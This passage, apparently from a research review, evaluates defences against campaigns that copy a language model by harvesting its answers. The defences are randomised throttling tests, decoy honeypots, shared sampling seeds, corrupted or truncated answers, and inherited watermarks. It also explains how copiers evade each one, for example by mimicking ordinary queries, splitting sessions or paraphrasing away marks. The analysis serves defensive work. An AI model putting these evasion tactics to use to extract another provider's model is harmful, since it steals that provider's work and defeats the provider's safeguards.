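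## Acting when observation cannot decide

The limits described so far apply to a provider that only observes queries. A provider can also slow some accounts and see how others react, change its answers to make them less useful as training data, or put marks in its answers and look for those marks in a competitor's model. Some of these measures can work even when the copier's queries match ordinary traffic.

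### Slowing accounts at random

Suppose a provider suspects a group of accounts but cannot tell whether they belong to a campaign. If it slows them down, a copier may move the work to other accounts. This is realistic, since Khilar cites a September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI that describes campaigns that automatically switch to other access routes. An unrelated customer would not normally send more queries because a stranger's account slowed down.

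The other accounts' traffic also changes for reasons of its own. If the provider slowed the group in the week before school exams, mathematics queries would rise elsewhere with or without a campaign. Khilar therefore proposes letting chance decide when to slow the group, and analysing the result with a randomisation test, a method that the statistician R. A. Fisher described in 1935:

1. Before starting, the provider fixes the group to slow, a separate set of accounts to watch, and a measure of their reaction, such as how much more mathematics they send in slowed weeks than in normal ones.
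2. Each week, it tosses a coin to decide whether to slow the group.
3. At the end, it computes the measure for the schedule that the coins produced.
4. It recomputes the measure for every other schedule the coins could have produced, using the same recorded traffic.

If $Z$ is the real schedule, $Y$ the watched accounts' traffic and $V$ the measure, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{\text{number of schedules } z \text{ with } V(z,Y)\ge V(Z,Y)}{\text{number of possible schedules}}.$$

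There are $2^{12}-2=4{,}094$ possible schedules over twelve weeks, excluding the two where the group is always or never slow. If the watched accounts don't react, their traffic would have been the same under any schedule. The real schedule is then a random pick from the 4,094 and has less than a 1 percent chance of ranking among the top 40.

This reasoning does not require a model of ordinary traffic. It holds however uneven exams, trends and shared deadlines make the traffic, because the coins are independent of them. A copier also cannot distort the comparison by building up a campaign slowly, a tactic that badly weakened the detectors that take their thresholds from past weeks.

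The test needs at least seven weeks to reach a p-value below 1 percent. Six weeks allow only 62 schedules, so the smallest possible p-value is 1.6 percent. Seven weeks allow 126, but the p-value falls below 1 percent only if the real schedule ranks first.

### What the simulation found

Khilar simulated the test with a campaign of 50 accounts sending generated mathematics problems, placed among 250 to 10,000 accounts from the WildChat log. The simulation used multi-outlier selection to choose the group to slow. The watched accounts were the 50 whose queries differed from ordinary traffic in the direction most similar to that group's.

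In 120 runs where nothing reacted to the slowing, the test raised one false alarm at the 1 percent level, close to the expected 1.2. When the slowed group held around half of the colluders, the test caught every campaign that moved its work to other accounts in the same week or the next. The test missed campaigns that did not move their work, but those campaigns lost 40 percent of their throughput. Among 10,000 accounts, the slowed group contained all 50 colluders, so no colluders outside it could take over the work.

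Khilar also simulated an innocent team of 20 accounts that shared a queue of work, and slowed half of the accounts. The team moved its work too, and the test raised an alarm in 82 to 98 percent of runs. These alarms are statistically correct because the watched accounts did react, but they show only that the accounts share work, not that anyone is copying the model. If such teams are common among a provider's customers, the $\alpha/\pi$ bound applies again, now to queries and reactions taken together.

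A campaign whose queries match ordinary traffic could still reveal itself by moving its work to other accounts when some are slowed. But the provider first has to choose the right accounts to slow and to watch. In the simulation, it chose them by analysing queries, which worked because the campaign sent generated problems. If the queries matched ordinary traffic, the provider would need another lead, such as account records.

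Khilar estimates that the test would also slow between 16 and 42 legitimate accounts for each campaign it detected, based on the accuracy of multi-outlier selection in populations of 5,000 to 7,552 accounts. Twelve weekly periods take almost three months, during which a campaign sending 1,640 queries a week could collect nearly 20,000 answers. A campaign that lasts ten days, as Zhipu's did, would end before the third coin toss. Shorter periods would give a quicker result, but a copier could then wait for the slow period to pass.

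A gentler version randomises the answers instead of the speed. In a toy simulation, Khilar ended each answer with one of four equivalent suggestions for a follow-up question, chosen at random. If accounts tend to take up suggestions that only other accounts have seen, they are probably sharing answers. With 10 percent uptake, the test detected an answer-sharing campaign within four weeks in 62 percent of runs, but it flagged an innocent team that shared answers exactly as often. It never detected a campaign that used a fixed list of prompts.

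### Leading the copier to useless knowledge

A honeypot is a decoy that wastes an intruder's effort. Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, designed one for copiers who base their next questions on previous answers. For each subject, they prepared 1,500 questions, such as ones about obsolete medical theories, whose true answers help little with the subject's usual tasks. Each answer mentions three other decoy topics, and none leads back to useful ones.

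The system scores each query by its length, its use of words such as "define" and "explain", and how long the session has lasted. Once the score passes a threshold, the system adds a sentence mentioning a decoy topic to the normal answer. A copier who asks about that topic learns of three more, and can keep using up queries without learning much of value.

Dai and Dong tested this with GPT-4.1 as the victim and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the student. After 500 queries, the honeypot had lowered the student's agreement with the victim from 44.0 to 37.8 percent, averaged over five benchmarks in medicine, finance and law. On medical questions, they also compared copiers who choose their queries in different ways:

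| How the copier chooses queries | Queries spent on decoys | Fall in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| From terms in earlier answers | 75.5% | 7.8 points |
| From a fixed pool, by the student's uncertainty | 29.8% | 4.4 points |
| From a list fixed in advance | 20.0% | 2.7 points |
| To resemble ordinary questions | 7.7% | 0.9 points |

The honeypot had almost no effect on the last copier, whose queries come closest to matching ordinary traffic. The fall of 0.9 points is smaller than its standard deviation of 1.1 across five runs. This copier rarely sets off the suspicion score and does not read the answers for ideas. Splitting the 500 queries among 20 sessions made the honeypot similarly ineffective, even against the copier who does read the answers, because the score resets with each session.

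The decoys can also run out. With 1,000 medical queries, the honeypot lowered agreement by 11.3 points, but with 2,000 it lowered it by only 8.1. A campaign of several hundred thousand queries would need far more decoys.

The harm to ordinary users is probably small. The system flagged none of 8,242 innocent questions, though Dai and Dong took these from benchmarks and scored them one at a time, so the result is weak evidence about long sessions. Under the published formula, with the settings for 500 queries, any session of 179 questions, each at least eight tokens long, would pass the threshold, whatever its subject. But an innocent user whose session passed it would only see an odd extra sentence. The honeypot hinders one kind of copier, and it gives the provider no proof of copying.

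### Sharing randomness between accounts

A language model normally chooses each token partly at random, so 50 accounts that ask the same question can receive 50 different worked solutions. That variety is useful for training. Diao and colleagues propose lossless anti-distillation sampling, which reduces the variety by controlling the random numbers.

The provider first sorts queries into groups with similar meanings. When account $u$ sends its $n$-th query in group $i$, the provider generates the answer from the seed

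$$s=\mathrm{SG}(i,n),$$

where SG is a secret function that never gives two pairs the same seed. The account itself does not enter the formula. Every account's first percentage problem therefore uses the same random numbers, every account's second uses another set, and so on. If 50 new accounts ask an identical question, they all receive the same solution.

A customer with one account never gets the same seed twice. If the seeds behave like fresh random numbers, each answer has the same distribution as it would without the method and is independent of the customer's other answers. The method is lossless in this sense, and the provider does not have to identify a suspect.

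In the simplest case, where every request is the same, $K$ accounts that each collect $T$ answers get $K$ copies of one set of $T$ answers. Diao and colleagues prove that the bound on the gap between the student's error on its training data and on new data then shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ instead of $1/\sqrt{KT}$. With 50 accounts, the bound is about seven times as large. When queries vary, their theorem predicts a substantial loss if the queries fall into far fewer groups than the copier has accounts.

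Their tests on language models used at least 7,500 groups for each task, so the theorem explains little of the result. The copier sent ten versions of each training problem, and queries in the same group shared a seed 70 percent of the time:

| Test | Student | Gain, independent answers | Gain, shared randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 29.8 points | 19.1 points |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 49.5 points | 36.4 points |
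| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 14.6 points | 8.9 points |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 26.5 points | 21.4 points |
| HumanEval (programming) | Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 points | 8.5 points |

The students lost between 19 and 44 percent of their gains, a substantial loss that still leaves the copier most of the benefit. In a separate test on image generators, the effect depended heavily on how much randomness the accounts shared. On a measure where lower is better, the student scored 8.5 with independent images and 29.8 with fully shared randomness. When the accounts shared 70 percent of the randomness and the provider sorted 70 percent of the queries correctly, the score was 9.2, hardly worse than with no defence.

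The method applies to every account, so a copier can't escape it by making its traffic look ordinary. But it hurts the copier only when several accounts ask similar questions. It therefore works well against a copier that sends ten versions of every problem, and less well against a relay, whose customers ask about many different things. Diao and colleagues expect the effect to weaken as queries spread over more groups. A copier could also avoid the shared seeds by keeping similar queries in one account, but that account would become busier and more narrowly focused, and so easier to notice.

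Some of the burden falls on customers who use many accounts. Diao and colleagues warn that large academic evaluations would receive less varied answers and recommend giving them separate access without shared randomness. The provider would then have to decide who is a genuine evaluator, the same problem that benchmark runs cause for detectors.

### Rewriting, corrupting and withholding answers

A provider can also alter the finished answer. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang tested nine ways of doing this: paraphrasing at three strengths, replacing 5, 15 or 30 percent of answers with plausible wrong ones, cutting answers off at two lengths, and removing the worked steps. He then measured what each did to the student and to the answers that ordinary users receive. These are the mathematics scores for some of the defences:

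| Change to the answers | Student's score | Score of the answers users receive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 78.4% |
| Strongest paraphrasing | 69.4% | 72.2% |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| Cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 68.2% |
| Worked steps removed | 31.4% | 12.6% |

The wrong answers lowered scores by about 18 points for ordinary users and about one point for the student. Across nine defences and three benchmarks, the student kept at least 93 percent of its undefended score in 26 of 27 cases. The exception was mathematics without the worked steps, where the student ended up worse than before any training. Jiang concludes that defences of this kind are generally insufficient.

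The evidence comes from one teacher and one student of the same model family, and the student may have been too capable to gain much from good answers or lose much from altered ones. On the other hand, Jiang's copier accepted every answer. A copier who discarded wrong answers, or trained the student to work out its own steps towards the correct results, could weaken these defences further.

Removing the steps from a finished solution should not change its final answer, so the fall in the score from 78.4 to 12.6 percent is puzzling. It suggests that the procedure often lost or garbled the answer. If so, the student also trained on damaged answers, and the experiment overstates both the protection and the harm to users. A provider could keep the correct answer by letting its model reason in full and then showing only a summary, though users would find the answer harder to check.

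Anthropic already handles Claude's reasoning this way. In October 2026, it claimed that new safeguards had cut the data harvested from its models by about 90 to 99 percent. The figure is self-reported and can include only the harvesting Anthropic knows about. Even a large total reduction would not by itself show that natural queries had become easier to detect, because it could come from limiting access to reasoning. That limit applies to every account, including those whose queries match ordinary traffic, while detection stops only the accounts that the provider recognises.

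Altering every answer does not depend on identifying suspicious traffic, so ordinary users are made worse off too. It may reduce how much a model trained on the answers learns, but it does not show whether anyone has copied the original model.

### Marks that a student inherits

The last option is to wait for the student and examine it. A provider can give its answers a slight statistical pattern that readers do not notice, and a student that imitates the answers may pick up the pattern. Suppose that the provider secretly divides the vocabulary into two equal halves and makes its model favour one of them slightly. An unrelated model would use favoured tokens 50 percent of the time, while a student might use them 52 percent of the time. In a sample of $n$ tokens, that surplus amounts to

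$$\frac{0.52-0.50}{0.5/\sqrt n}=0.04\sqrt n$$

standard deviations. With 10,000 tokens it is four, which would happen by chance about once in 30,000 tests if the tokens were independent. Real text is less random than that, so the provider would have to check the test on unrelated models.

Diao and colleagues report that Sander and colleagues (2024) found such traces can remain detectable after training, even when only a small part of the training data was marked. Diao and colleagues also note that most marking schemes change the distribution of the answers, so ordinary users may get somewhat worse answers.

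Liu and colleagues, the larger team that tested the MMD detector on batches of 50 queries, included marks in the same benchmark. It covers three query detectors, three methods that alter answers to make them poor training material, three that plant marks, and DuFFin, which plants nothing. DuFFin measures how closely a suspect model's answers to a set of test questions match the victim's. Unrelated models answer the same questions for comparison.

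For methods that alter or mark answers, the researchers collected plain and changed answers to the same queries and trained a new student model on each set, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the teacher and Qwen2.5-7B as the student. They measured the strength of the mark separately from the student's ability, because a clearly marked student can still be an excellent copy of the teacher.

Their main finding about defences is that effectiveness varies from one extraction attack to another. Some attacks train the student to imitate the teacher's answers directly, while others train it to prefer the teacher's answers to its own, so there is no reason to expect every mark to carry over equally well. A provider that has tested its mark against one training method can't assume that it will survive another.

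A copier may try to remove a mark by rewriting the answers before training. Liu and colleagues tested automatic paraphrasing and translation into French and back, training a new student on each set of rewritten answers. They found that weakening the marks can also reduce the student's ability and its agreement with the victim. In Jiang's tests, paraphrasing alone did the student little harm, but those tests used a different paraphraser and unmarked answers. It is still unclear how much removing a mark harms the student.

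Marks do not depend on recognising the queries, so they can work against matching traffic. They could also work when a company buys stored transcripts and never queries the model, as SenseTime did. But the provider has to suspect a particular model and be able to test it, and by then the copying is finished. A positive result is also weak evidence of how the company obtained the answers. People post chatbot answers on public websites, and a company that trains on those pages could pick up a mark without running an extraction campaign.
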